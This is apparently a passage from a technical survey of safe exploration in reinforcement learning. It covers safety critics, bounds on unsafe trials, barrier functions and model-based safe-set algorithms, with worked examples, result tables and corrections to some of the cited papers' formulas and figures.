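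The paper's own formula has H* in place of n, which leaves out the step into the irrecoverable state, so the exponent should be H* + 1. For the cart at speed 4, the paper's formula would allow any C above 0.37. But with C = 0.4, a course that earns 1 at each of four steps and then crashes is worth 0.81, while a safe course with no reward is worth 0.

The algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), begins with data from a random policy. It then repeats the following steps:

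1. The agent completes a real episode with its current policy.
2. The program fits several neural-network models to all the real data.
3. The program calculates C from the highest and lowest rewards so far.
4. Starting from states the agent has visited, the program simulates ten steps with the current policy, choosing one of the models at random for each step.
5. The program updates the Q-values and the policy on a mixture of 10 per cent real and 90 per cent simulated data.

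The cart could learn from a simulated crash that it must not accelerate at distance 9 and speed 3. This works only if models fitted at lower speeds also predict correctly at speed 4. A longer simulation would reveal crashes further ahead but accumulate more error. Thomas and colleagues tried five and ten steps, and ten worked slightly better.

They also prove a safety guarantee for a more cautious version, which uses the worst prediction in a set that always contains the true next state. The guarantee does not cover the algorithm they tested, which averages over the models because using the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore.

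An appendix sketches an extension to random systems, in which actions with a failure probability below p count as safe. Any other action must lead to failure within H steps with a probability of at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, a suitable penalty exists only if qγᴴ is greater than p. The appendix also states that q cannot exceed p, which would make this condition impossible to meet. The condition can hold only if every unsafe action has a failure probability well above p.

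### Violations in four walking and running tasks

Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with four other methods: the direct version of Recovery RL, the method from *Learning to be Safe*, and two that penalise the policy according to a critic. Four simulated robots had to move forwards as fast as possible, with five training runs per method.

The paper plots violations as curves and does not give totals for each task. Thomas and colleagues report that SMBPO matched or exceeded the returns of model-free methods with a fraction of their violations. The same algorithm with C = 0 learned about as quickly but failed more often, so the model alone did not make exploration safe. Larger values of C reduced violations further but slowed reward growth.

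The critics in this comparison could warn of a failure only shortly before it happened. Thomas and colleagues tuned the discount and the threshold for Recovery RL and kept the same values for the other methods. The last column, derived from these settings and the definition of the critic, shows how many steps before an inevitable failure an exact critic's estimate would first exceed the threshold.

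| Robot | Violation | Discount | Threshold | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Falls over | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 steps |
| Cheetah | Head touches the ground | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 steps |
| Ant | Falls over | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Humanoid | Falls over | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 step |

SMBPO looked ten steps ahead, so its advantage may come partly from the longer horizon and not only from using a model. It also had a description of the failure states that it could apply to simulated states, while a critic needs only a signal when a real failure happens. The comparison left out the planned version of Recovery RL, which was the stronger version in the block tasks, and the conservative critic, whose code was not available. A single SMBPO run took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor.

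### The shortage of failures

The main objection to safety critics is that they must learn from the failures they are meant to prevent. A critic trained on few failures is also least reliable in unfamiliar states, which an exploring agent keeps reaching. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that an agent with only a failure signal and no earlier data must fail a few times. *Learning to be Safe* lists states and actions outside the critic's training data as a problem for future work.

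One option is to collect examples of failure before training. In the block task, Recovery RL performed much worse when its critic and recovery policy started without recorded data. Stopping their updates during training reduced performance far less. The standard data set for this task had 20,000 steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance.

Those recordings contained deliberate violations. In the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent in various regions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the block tasks, they guided the arm towards the red block and added random movements near it to make toppling likely. The comparison of violations during training excludes these, just as the 2026 count by Eisele and colleagues excludes any failures during the initial recording. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that such demonstrations are less harmful than uncontrolled failures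 because a person can supervise them. That is plausible for a robot arm that nudges a block, but a helicopter crash may do serious damage even under supervision. The recordings also cover only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to demonstrate.

The other solution is to make the critic pessimistic, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues do, but this can make a mistake persist. If the program keeps rejecting a harmless action, that action becomes rarer in the data. While the policy keeps proposing it, the ratio π/μ grows and the estimated danger rises further. Policy updates counteract this by making the policy propose the action less often, but then the agent may never learn that the action was harmless. The robust shields that Brorholt and colleagues tested in 2026 carry a similar risk.

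In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues likewise find that existing methods often sacrifice performance by being too cautious. They add that some critics produce estimates so diffuse that they give little indication of how to improve the policy. Their Uncertain Safety Critic adjusts its pessimism according to its uncertainty.

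## How many unsafe trials an agent needs, from 2021

An agent that starts without recorded failures has to learn from its own, so its designer needs to know how many to expect. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, derived upper limits on this number for an agent that has no prior knowledge and receives only a signal of 1 when damage occurs and 0 otherwise. They argue that finding the safe actions is easier than finding the best one, because the agent only has to sort actions into two groups, without estimating how good each one is.

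### Slot machines that can do damage

Suppose the agent faces a row of slot machines, and each machine has its own fixed probability μ of doing damage when pulled. The agent wants to avoid every machine with μ above zero. It can pull any machine and drop each one the first time it does damage. A safe machine never does damage, so the agent never drops one by mistake.

Let N be the expected number of pulls before the agent drops an unsafe machine. The agent pulls once, and with probability 1 − μ nothing happens and it is back where it started. Therefore

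N = 1 + (1 − μ)N, which gives N = 1/μ.

The agent may stop playing before it has found every unsafe machine, which can only lower the count. So its expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/μ over the unsafe machines, no matter how long it plays or in what order it tries the machines.

With three unsafe machines that do damage with probability 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the limit is 2 + 10 + 100 = 112 pulls. The machine that is least dangerous per pull accounts for 100 of those pulls. The agent drops each machine the first time it does damage, so it suffers damage at most three times. If every pull counts as a trial, at most three trials are unsafe.

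The agent also spends time on safe machines. If there are seven of these and the agent picks at random among the machines it has not dropped, the paper's formula limits the expected number of pulls until it has found all three unsafe ones to

(1/0.01) × (10/3 + 9/2 + 8/1), or about 1,583.

But the agent cannot tell when it has finished. A machine with a 1 per cent chance of damage per pull has a 37 per cent chance of causing none in 100 pulls. If the agent knew that every unsafe machine had at least a 1 per cent chance of damage per pull, it could declare a machine safe after 459 harmless pulls and be wrong about an unsafe one at most 1 per cent of the time.

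Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada had already shown in *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (2020) that exposure, which they called "handicap", stays bounded. Regret, the reward an agent loses while looking for the best machine, by contrast keeps growing as the agent plays.

### A lower limit for the same machines

Castellano and colleagues prove only upper limits, but a short argument gives a lower one. Until its first damage, an unsafe machine behaves exactly like a safe one. Consider any rule that keeps a perfectly safe machine with probability at least 1 − α and goes on pulling every machine it keeps. This rule makes the nth pull of an unsafe machine with probability at least

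(1 − α)(1 − μ)ⁿ⁻¹,

because the first n − 1 pulls may all have been harmless. Adding up over n gives an expected exposure of at least (1 − α)/μ. For a rule that never drops a safe machine, α is zero and the lower limit equals the upper one, so no such rule can do better than dropping each machine at its first damage.

Multiplying by μ gives the expected number of damage events, which is at least 1 − α per unsafe machine. Without outside information, an agent that keeps playing must therefore also give up some safe machines to cause fewer than one damage event per unsafe machine on average.

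### When some damage is acceptable

If a designer accepts machines that do damage in up to 10 per cent of pulls, a single damage event no longer proves that a machine is unsafe. Castellano and colleagues use a sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The agent keeps a score for each machine that compares how well the machine's record fits a damage probability of μ with how well it fits a lower one, μ − ε.

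With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, each damage event adds log(0.1/0.05) = 0.693 to the score, and each harmless pull subtracts log(0.95/0.9) = 0.054. The agent drops the machine when the score reaches log(1/α), which is 3.0 for α = 0.05. Five damage events in a row are enough to reach this threshold, and about 13 harmless pulls cancel one damage event.

The test eventually drops every machine above the 10 per cent limit. It drops a machine at or below μ − ε with probability at most α. The expected number of pulls of a machine above the limit is at most

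[log(1/α) + log(μ/(μ − ε))] / k,

where k is the average change in score per pull for a machine that does damage with probability exactly μ. The paper has 1 + log(1/α)/k instead, which is slightly too low because the test can stop only on a pull that does damage, and such a pull raises the score by more than the average.

| α | ε | Expected pulls of an unsafe machine, at most | Machines wrongly dropped, on average |
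|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 179 | up to 5% of those at or below 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 67 | up to 50% of those at or below 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 37 | up to 5% of those at or below 0.01 |

The agent can thus reduce its exposure by discarding more safe machines, or by giving no assurance about machines between μ − ε and μ. With the settings in the top row, the score rises on average for any machine above about 0.072, so the agent will eventually drop some machines that the designer would have accepted. Tolerance also leads to more damage, since a machine just above the limit may do damage about 18 times on average before the agent drops it, compared with once under the strict rule.

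Castellano and colleagues simulated 1,000 machines with damage probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. Over 16 runs, larger values of α and ε reduced exposure but made the agent discard more safe machines. A program that uses recorded runs to learn when it may take an action can be similarly overcautious. According to *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017), the conditions it learns may be so strict that it misses an existing plan.

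### Marking actions whose damage comes later

A slot machine causes damage immediately, but a cart that accelerates too late hits the wall several steps later. For tasks with delayed damage, Castellano and colleagues use a *barrier function* B(s, a). It is 0 if the agent can avoid damage with certainty after taking action a in state s, and −∞ if some chance of damage remains whatever the agent does next. Exposure is then the number of steps on which the agent takes an action whose barrier value is −∞.

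The agent starts with B = 0 everywhere. After a step to state s′ with damage signal d, it updates

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max B(s′, a′).

The logarithm is 0 if an action causes no damage and −∞ if it does. The update therefore marks an action as unsafe if the action causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. It never marks a safe action. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) introduced an early version of this update.

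Before the agent can mark the cart's fatal acceleration from distance 9 and speed 3, it has to mark every action in every state the cart could pass through on the way to the crash.

| State | Actions that crash at once | Unsafe actions that do not |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0, v = 2 | 3 | 0 |
| d = 1, v = 4 | 3 | 0 |
| d = 0, v = 5 | 3 | 0 |
| d = 2, v = 3 | 2 | 1 |
| d = 5, v = 4 | 0 | 3 |
| d = 9, v = 3 | 0 | 1 |

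Learning to avoid this one mistake takes 16 unsafe actions, including 11 crashes, even if the agent tries them in the best order, starting with the states closest to the wall. If it accelerates from distance 9 before it has marked the later states, its exposure rises by one, but it learns nothing and has to make the same mistake again later.

A poor order increases exposure but doesn't raise the maximum number of crashes. Each crash marks the action that caused it, so an agent that avoids marked actions crashes at most once for each unsafe state-action pair.

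### How the delay enters the bound

For the bound, Castellano and colleagues assume that the agent can try any unmarked pair of state and action whenever it likes, as in a simulator. It picks one at random each time. Let n be the number of pairs and ρ the smallest probability of any transition that can happen at all. The *lag* L is the largest number of steps before the damage from a doomed state can appear, which is 3 for the states in the table. The expected exposure is at most

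(L + 1) × (n/ρ) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n).

The paper replaces the sum in the last bracket with log(n + 1), which is slightly too small.

The proof treats each try of an unsafe state-action pair as a random draw that may reveal the pair as unsafe. It starts with states where damage can follow immediately whatever the agent does. In these states, each try of an action has a chance of at least ρ of revealing that the action is unsafe. Once the agent has marked all these actions, it can detect unsafe actions one step earlier when they lead to a marked state. The argument continues backwards through L layers of doomed states. One more layer covers unsafe actions in states that are still safe, such as accelerating from distance 9.

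With 100 states, 3 actions, ρ = 0.1 and a lag of 3, the bound is about 75,000. A lag of 7 would double it. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, partly because it counts every try, including tries of safe actions. There can be at most 300 damage events, because there are only 300 state-action pairs.

They point out that known methods for learning a nearly optimal policy need a number of samples that grows with 1/(1 − γ)³ and with the accuracy required, neither of which appears in their bound. But a strict safety rule must also cover very rare accidents. If a dangerous transition happens once in a million tries, the agent needs a million tries on average to encounter it, whereas an agent that only needs a nearly optimal return may be able to ignore that transition.

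### A robot in a walled square

Castellano and colleagues tested the barrier on a simulated robot that moved at 0.5 metres per second in a square with an obstacle in the middle. Touching the obstacle or an outer wall counted as damage. The robot chose a new heading every half second. The researchers divided its position and heading into 3,528 cells with 8 actions each, which gave 28,224 cell-action pairs.

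The agent learned the barrier over 2 million episodes. Each episode began in a random state and ended with a collision or after 100 steps. The agent chose at random among unmarked actions. A Q-learning agent then used this barrier while learning to drive from one corner to another, and a standard Q-learning agent learned the same task without it. Both lost 100 points for a collision and gained 100 for reaching the goal.

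In tests without random exploration, the agent with the barrier reached the goal in 100 of 100 runs at every stage shown. The standard agent reached it in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes and again after 50,000. When both succeeded, the agent with the barrier was usually faster. It also kept further from the obstacle, possibly because each cell combines many positions, and one collision from any of these marks the action for the whole cell.

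The comparison leaves out the 2 million episodes of barrier training, 40 times as many as the standard agent had. Castellano and colleagues don't report the collisions in those episodes. There were at most 28,224, one per state-action pair, provided the robot never started in a state where every action was already marked. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the barrier reduces the total number of unsafe trials. But the barrier doesn't depend on the reward, so the robot could reuse it for other goals in the same square without retraining it.

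### What planning and knowledge could remove

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, replace trial-by-trial marking with a calculation. They also allow a fixed amount of damage per run. For each state and action, a program computes the smallest budget that is certain to be enough:

k(s, a) = max [damage possible on this step (0 or 1) + min k(s′, a′)],

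where the maximum runs over all possible next states and the minimum over the actions there. The agent may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least k.

A budget limits the damage in every run, which is stricter than limiting the average across runs. In one example, the action "left" earns a point and does one unit of damage each time, and "right" ends the run. With a budget of five, the best policy goes left exactly five times. With an average limit of five, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step, so it exceeds five units in about a third of runs.

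The calculation needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. If the agent has to find out, it can try every pair N times, where

N ≥ (1/ρ) log(2|S|²|A|/δ),

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the permitted probability of missing something. In the example with 100 states and 3 actions, δ = 0.01 requires 157 tries per pair, or 47,100 in all, whatever the lag. But the agent tries harmful actions as often as harmless ones, so an action that always does damage would do so 157 times.

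An agent could combine the advantages of both methods by storing every transition it sees and repeating the barrier update over all of them after each step. Each dangerous transition would then have to appear only once, even if the agent has not yet learned that it is dangerous. The cart would not have to accelerate from distance 9 a second time. By the same slot-machine argument, this should remove the factor L + 1 and reduce the bound in the example from 75,000 to about 19,000, though Castellano and colleagues do not prove it.

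Prior knowledge could remove the other factors. If a designer lists all possible transitions, the agent doesn't have to wait for the rare ones, which removes 1/ρ. If the list also includes the transitions that do damage, the program can compute the safe actions before the first trial, and exposure falls to zero. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues rely on this kind of list. A formula can replace the separate mark for each pair. For example, an agent that knows the form of the cart's braking margin but not the strength of its brakes has to learn only one number, which it can measure on slow runs far from the wall. No theorem in these papers covers this case, but the formula probably helps because one braking test gives information about every speed, whereas pulling one slot machine gives none about the next. Methods such as *ActSafe* (2024) instead choose only among policies already proved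 safe.

More knowledge does not always lead to fewer unsafe actions. In a bridge-crossing task in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent with highly informative prior beliefs entered unsafe states 14.4 times on average and crossed successfully 407 times. With different prior beliefs, it entered unsafe states 0.5 times and crossed 385 times.

### Safety critics without a discount

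A table with one entry per state and action is impractical for most robots. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, therefore trained a neural network to label each action 0 (safe) or 1 (unsafe). The labels b have to satisfy

b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) min b(s′, a′),

where i(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 otherwise. Unlike the critics of Fisac and colleagues, this equation has no discount, which can make a doomed state look safe.

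Without a discount, the equation has several solutions. Castellano and colleagues prove that all but one of them describe a set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever and which it cannot enter from outside. The exception labels everything unsafe, which satisfies the equation because every action then leads to a state where all actions are unsafe. The barrier table avoids this solution by starting with every action permitted and marking only those proved unsafe. A network can learn it, so Castellano and colleagues also train the network on examples they know to be safe.

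Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that must not fall below the horizontal, using a small grid of states near the upright position as safe examples. Over five runs, the agent failed less often during training than one with a discounted critic. After training, it was almost perfectly safe and still used a wide range of actions. The discounted critic reached 100 per cent safety only with strict thresholds that permitted fewer actions. The researchers describe these tests as preliminary. Their theorem requires the equation to hold in every state, but training enforces it only for recorded transitions.

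Discounted critics are still in use. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains one for robot policies that take images and language as input, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* also uses one. Both papers include proofs that the discounted update is a contraction, but that does not limit how many unsafe actions the agent takes before its estimates are accurate.

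## Cautious planning inside learned models, up to 2026

An agent does not have to learn from damage if it starts with behaviour its designer knows to be safe and a model that gives a range of error for every prediction. It goes only where even the worst plausible prediction is safe, and the data it collects there lets it go a little further next time. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this idea with a Lyapunov function to enlarge a region around a target. Other methods apply it to sets of states or policies that need not lead to a target.

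### How a safe set grows on a grid

Moldovan and Abbeel studied safe exploration in systems with a finite number of states in 2012. In 2015, Sui and colleagues published SafeOpt, which tunes a machine by trying only settings that are safe with high probability. SafeOpt can jump to any such setting, but a robot has to travel to a new state and may be unable to leave it. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause therefore considered both reaching a state and returning from it when they extended the approach to finite Markov decision processes in 2016. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) build on this work, using a planetary rover as their example.

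The rover knows where each move takes it, but not how safe each cell of its map is. Let g(s) be the safety margin of cell s, which must never be negative where the rover stands. The rover also knows a number L such that the margins of two cells differ by at most L times the distance between them. If l(s′) is the lowest plausible margin of a safe cell s′, then a cell s passes the test when

l(s′) − L × (distance from s to s′) ≥ 0.

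A cell that passes joins the safe set if the rover can reach it from the old set in one move and return there through cells that pass.

Take six cells with L = 2 and measurements that are accurate to within 1:

| A (start) | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

A ledge separates the rows. The rover can drop from A to D or from B to E but cannot climb back up. A ramp between C and F lets it drive both ways.

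| Rover measures at | Measurement | Lowest plausible margin | Cells that pass | Safe set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B |
| B | 5 | 4 | all six | A, B, C, D, E |

After the first measurement, D passes the test but F does not, and the only way back from D leads through F, so the rover stays on the upper row. After the second measurement, F also passes. The rover can now return through F, so D and E join the set. F joins one step later, because the rover can then reach it in one move.

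The expansion can also stop too early. Suppose a belt two cells wide, with a true margin of 1 throughout, separates the rover from a safe plateau. The rover can enter the first row of the belt, but even an exact measurement there guarantees a margin of only 1 − 2 = −1 in the next row, so the rover never crosses, although every cell on the way is safe. If the cells were half as wide, the margin could change by only 1 per cell, and exact measurements would get the rover across.

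### ActSafe: uncertainty as a reward and as a cost

*ActSafe* works with a set of safe policies because a program cannot list every state of a car or a robot arm, as it can for a small grid. The expected total cost of each T-step episode must not exceed a limit d. The designer knows which states and actions incur a cost, but not the dynamics.

The designer also supplies at least one policy that meets the limit, for example from a simulator or from demonstrations. A Gaussian process learns the dynamics and predicts μ(s, a) with uncertainty σ(s, a). The proof requires the real dynamics to lie within μ ± βσ everywhere with probability at least 1 − δ, where β comes from the theory. Every model inside this band counts as plausible.

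Let P(π) be the highest expected cost of policy π under any plausible model. A new policy π joins the safe set if the set already contains a policy π′ with

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much the costs of the two policies can differ. Suppose d is 10, P(π′) is 6 and D is 5. The sum is 11, so π stays out. If new data lowers P(π′) to 4.5, the sum falls to 9.5 and π joins.

Uncertainty counts against a policy in this test, but the agent seeks it out when exploring. During the first stage, the agent ignores its task and picks the safe policy with the largest expected total of ‖σ(s, a)‖ over the episode. This takes it to the places where its model is least certain, which is the quickest way to lower P. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising the task reward within the enlarged set.

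The main theorem has two parts, which both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. First, every episode's policy meets the limit on expected cost, though the actual cost of a single episode may exceed it. Second, after enough episodes the agent finds a policy within ε of the best one that a given number of expansions could reach from the starting set. The required number of episodes grows at least in proportion to T⁶/ε², where T is the episode length, so doubling T multiplies it by at least 64.

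The proved algorithm is hardly usable as it stands because D is very strict. For example, D is about 100,000x for two policies that differ by x in every action, if episodes last 100 steps, the maximum cost is 1 per step, process noise is 0.1 and the output of the dynamics changes no faster than the action. With one unit of cost to spare, the policies' actions may differ by only 0.00001. The researchers call the algorithm difficult to implement for continuous states and actions.

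Their scalable version drops the stored set and D. It searches for the most informative policy whose cost stays within the limit under the worst plausible model. For control from camera images, an ensemble of neural networks replaces the Gaussian process, and its members are the plausible models. The theorem does not cover this version, because nobody has shown that a handful of networks includes one that matches reality. The agent begins with 200,000 steps of data collection in which safety does not count. The researchers describe this as less than 5 per cent of all data and compare it to supervised practice, but any violations in that period carry real risk.

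With Gaussian processes, the algorithm incurred no safety cost in ten exploratory episodes on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole. A variant that relied on the model's average prediction broke the safety limits but reached a higher final reward. In the image-based Safety Gym tasks, the scalable version had far lower costs after the warm-up than its competitors, and slightly less reward than the best of them. In three other tasks that gave reward only at the goal, it did much better than an agent that explored for task reward alone, but broke the limit once.

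### Starting from a cautious policy

In ActSafe's first stage, the agent learns only the dynamics of its task and may earn little reward throughout. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) removes this stage. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a *prior policy* that is safe but slow or otherwise mediocre, and falls back on it whenever the agent's own plan becomes too risky.

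Before each action, the program adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and the prior policy chooses every later one. If the total exceeds the limit, the prior policy takes over immediately. For example, if the limit is 5 and the cost so far is 2, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 2.4, for a total of 4.4, but not one with an estimate of 3.5, for a total of 5.5.

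The program uses the average model and adds λ‖σ(s, a)‖ to the cost of every step, which makes the estimate pessimistic without searching for the worst model. The theorem prescribes a large λ. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, noise of 0.1 and costs of at most 1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 would add about 5.9 to the cost of each step, nearly six times the highest real cost. The prior policy would be in control almost all the time until the model was extremely accurate.

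The agent improves its policy in simulated episodes. Whenever the prior policy would take over, the simulation stops and the agent receives the return that policy would earn from there under the least favourable plausible model. The agent therefore has reason to avoid a takeover only if it finds a safe route with a higher return, such as 8 when the takeover is worth 6. Banerjee and colleagues' agents, by contrast, received a large penalty whenever their shield intervened. The agent also receives a bonus for uncertainty on top of the task reward, so it gathers information while it pursues its task.

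Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode meets the limit on expected cost. They also bound the regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best safe policy. If the other factors in the bound grow slowly, running 100 times as many episodes raises the bound only tenfold, so the bound on average regret per episode falls to a tenth. ActSafe's theorem, by contrast, bounds only the reward lost by the final policy.

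In practice, SOOPER also uses an ensemble of neural networks and measures uncertainty by the spread of their predictions. Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies for five simulated tasks under altered dynamics, then continued training under the true dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout in all five tasks, and no competing method that also did so performed clearly better. Each reported cost was an average over 128 runs, so individual runs may still have had a high cost.

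Another experiment trained a remote-controlled race car on a real track. The car made 60 decisions a second, and three tyres stood between it and its goal. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, the car roughly doubled its reward and stayed within the cost limit in all five training runs.

### World models without a guarantee

Other researchers plan in large learned models and accept some violations early on. Dreamer, a widely used algorithm, compresses observations into a short internal description and learns how that description changes. SafeDreamer adds a planner that samples sequences of actions, discards those whose predicted cost exceeds a fixed limit, and then samples new ones similar to the best that remain.

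In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) found the fixed limit hard to set. With a low limit the agent hardly explores, because early cost estimates are high and rule out most plans, but violations rise steeply when the limit is high. Counting only the costs predicted within the plan does not solve the problem, because a limit of 1 for every three steps allows about 70 violations in an episode of 200 steps.

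Their algorithm, SPOWL, instead compares plans with a policy trained to be safe. It simulates the policy for three steps and calculates its average predicted return and cost. The planner keeps only sequences with at least as high a return and no higher a cost. The agent then takes the planned action if its estimated reward and cost are both no worse than those of the policy's action. In most tasks, over 60 per cent of actions came from the planner.

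Latyshev and colleagues compared the algorithms on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with 5 million training steps. Each cell gives the final reward per episode, the final cost per episode and the cost per 1,000 steps over all of training. TD-MPC2 is a similar planner that ignores costs.

| Task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals, level 1 | 26.9 / 1.5 / 13.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 / 16.0 | 27.5 / 52.3 / 51.5 |
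| Point robot, reach goals, level 2 | 13.7 / 4.8 / 28.0 | 5.2 / 0 / 22.1 | 27.4 / 179.0 / 164.1 |
| Point robot, push a box | 18.7 / 1.8 / 10.3 | 12.5 / 7.3 / 7.1 | 20.8 / 34.2 / 35.3 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 / 26.9 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 15.9 | 33.4 / 103.3 / 121.9 |
| Car, reach goals | 31.3 / 1.0 / 11.3 | 6.6 / 0 / 12.7 | 34.8 / 51.2 / 56.3 |
| Four-legged Doggo, reach goals | 19.0 / 0.3 / 28.6 | 1.1 / 0 / 26.0 | 27.9 / 72.6 / 65.9 |
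| Four-legged Ant, reach goals | 38.9 / 2.0 / 27.5 | 0.2 / 0 / 21.8 | 61.0 / 70.9 / 68.2 |

SPOWL's final policies were nearly free of violations and earned more reward than SafeDreamer's in every task, but SPOWL was much less safe during training. In the first task, its training cost of 13.3 per 1,000 steps added up to about 66,500. Across the seven tasks, its training cost was between 17 and 43 per cent of TD-MPC2's. SafeDreamer had a lower training cost than SPOWL in five tasks, but in three of these it earned almost no reward.

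All the algorithms in this comparison received lists of sensor readings instead of camera images. SafeDreamer could not start collecting data in the Ant task, because it needs episodes of more than 16 steps and Ant episodes can end sooner.

### Three exploration algorithms from 2026

Three algorithms from 2026 are meant to keep the agent safe from the first episode, and they differ mainly in what they require. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) test each policy in many randomly drawn models. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) aim for zero violations in tasks with several competing rewards. Murali and colleagues (2026) want to reduce the computation needed for safe-set expansion so that it can run on a rover's computer.

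| | Starting knowledge | Guarantee, with high probability | Violations in training | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignola and colleagues | A rough model with a limit on its error, and a policy that is safe with room to spare under every model within that limit | Expected cost within the limit in every episode | None in two simulated tasks with Gaussian processes | Every policy update has to satisfy the limit in all sampled models |
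| Murali and colleagues | The effect of every move, some safe cells, and L | Every visited state is safe | None on a random grid or on Mars terrain | Constant time per measurement; 0.79 seconds to explore the Mars map |
| Li and colleagues | A policy strictly within the limits, and its expected costs | Expected cost within the limits in every episode | None, by the theorem | An optimisation over all combinations of step, state, action and next state, several times per episode |

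Vignola and colleagues sample a set of models instead of searching for the worst one. If the sample is large enough, at least one model in it is very close to reality, so a policy that is safe in all of them, with a small extra margin, is also safe on the real machine. They then use new data to trim every sampled model to fit the current range of error.

The required sample size is the weak point. The number of models M must be at least

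log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where n is the number of state variables, B limits the error of the initial model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With δ = 0.05, B = 1 and φ = 2, four state variables need about 66,000 models and eight need about 1.5 billion. A φ of 2 is generous, too. For 100-step episodes with noise of 0.1, four state variables, costs of at most 1 per step and one unit of cost to spare, the theorem requires one model to match reality to within 0.000005 everywhere. Vignola and colleagues find that far fewer samples work in practice, so their experiments support the method but not the conditions of the theorem.

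They also replace the exploration bonus with a constraint that each policy must pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the agent follows it. Exploration ends once no safe policy meets the minimum. On the pendulum, this found a good policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that first explored for three or five episodes. On a real race car, over three training runs, the algorithm improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit.

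For the rover, Murali and colleagues estimate the margin of each cell by averaging measurements from nearby cells. The program stores running totals for each cell, so adding a measurement takes the same time no matter how many came before. With a Gaussian process, doubling the number of measurements makes processing them take about eight times as long.

Murali and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 40 by 40 map of Martian terrain, counting slopes above 29 degrees as unsafe. An older method, based on Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds to explore the map and entered one unsafe cell. The researchers report that their algorithm certified 1,979 cells as safe and the older method 674. The figure of 1,979 cannot be right, because the map has only 1,600 cells and a sixth of them are unsafe. At most about 1,330 cells can be safe, which is about twice the older method's count rather than nearly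 three times.

The faster method is also more cautious. Averaging over neighbours introduces an error of up to L that more data cannot remove, and extending certainty to the next cell adds another L. With L = 0.08 and safety measured by the tangent of the slope, the method can certify a cell's neighbours as safe only if the cell's estimated slope is below about 21.5 degrees. A wide belt of slopes between 22 and 29 degrees would therefore stop the rover, even though those slopes are safe.

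Li and colleagues give "zero constraint violation" a narrower meaning than the words suggest. Before each episode, the program draws lots between the new policy and the one it knows to be safe. Suppose the limit is 4, the safe policy costs 1 on average and the new one might cost 6. The program then picks the safe policy with probability

(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = 0.4,

and the expected cost is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4, exactly at the limit. But in six episodes out of ten, the machine runs a policy that may exceed the limit by half. This is acceptable for a budget of energy or wear, less so for collisions.

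The safe policy's cost also needs to be well below the limit. One term in the bound on lost reward is proportional to H²/(limit − safe cost)², where H is the length of an episode. With H = 100, the factor is 100 if the gap is 10, and 10,000 if the gap is 1. The optimisation is also large, with 800,000 variables for 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps. If the designer does not know the safe policy's costs, the agent can estimate them by running it. If the agent starts without a safe policy, it has to find one, and the theorem then allows a constant but nonzero total violation.

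### Where the guarantees can fail

The guarantees of the model-based algorithms hold only if the real dynamics lie within the predicted range of error. In experiments on both the pendulum and the cart with a pole, Vignola and colleagues saw violations when they ignored this range and enforced the limit only in the average model. A Gaussian process gives a valid range if the designer makes suitable assumptions about how smooth the dynamics are. Neural networks offer less assurance, because the spread of an ensemble's predictions measures how much the networks disagree, not how wrong they are. Networks trained only on a dry track may all predict the same short braking distance on ice.

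Violations are usually counted only after a safe starting policy has been obtained. Wendl and colleagues trained one prior policy on 2 million recorded steps from Safety Gym, and Vignola and colleagues prepared their race car with recordings of real drives. If the policy comes from a simulator, the designer must know how much the simulator can differ from reality. Underestimating this difference invalidates the proof, while overestimating it may leave no policy that counts as safe.

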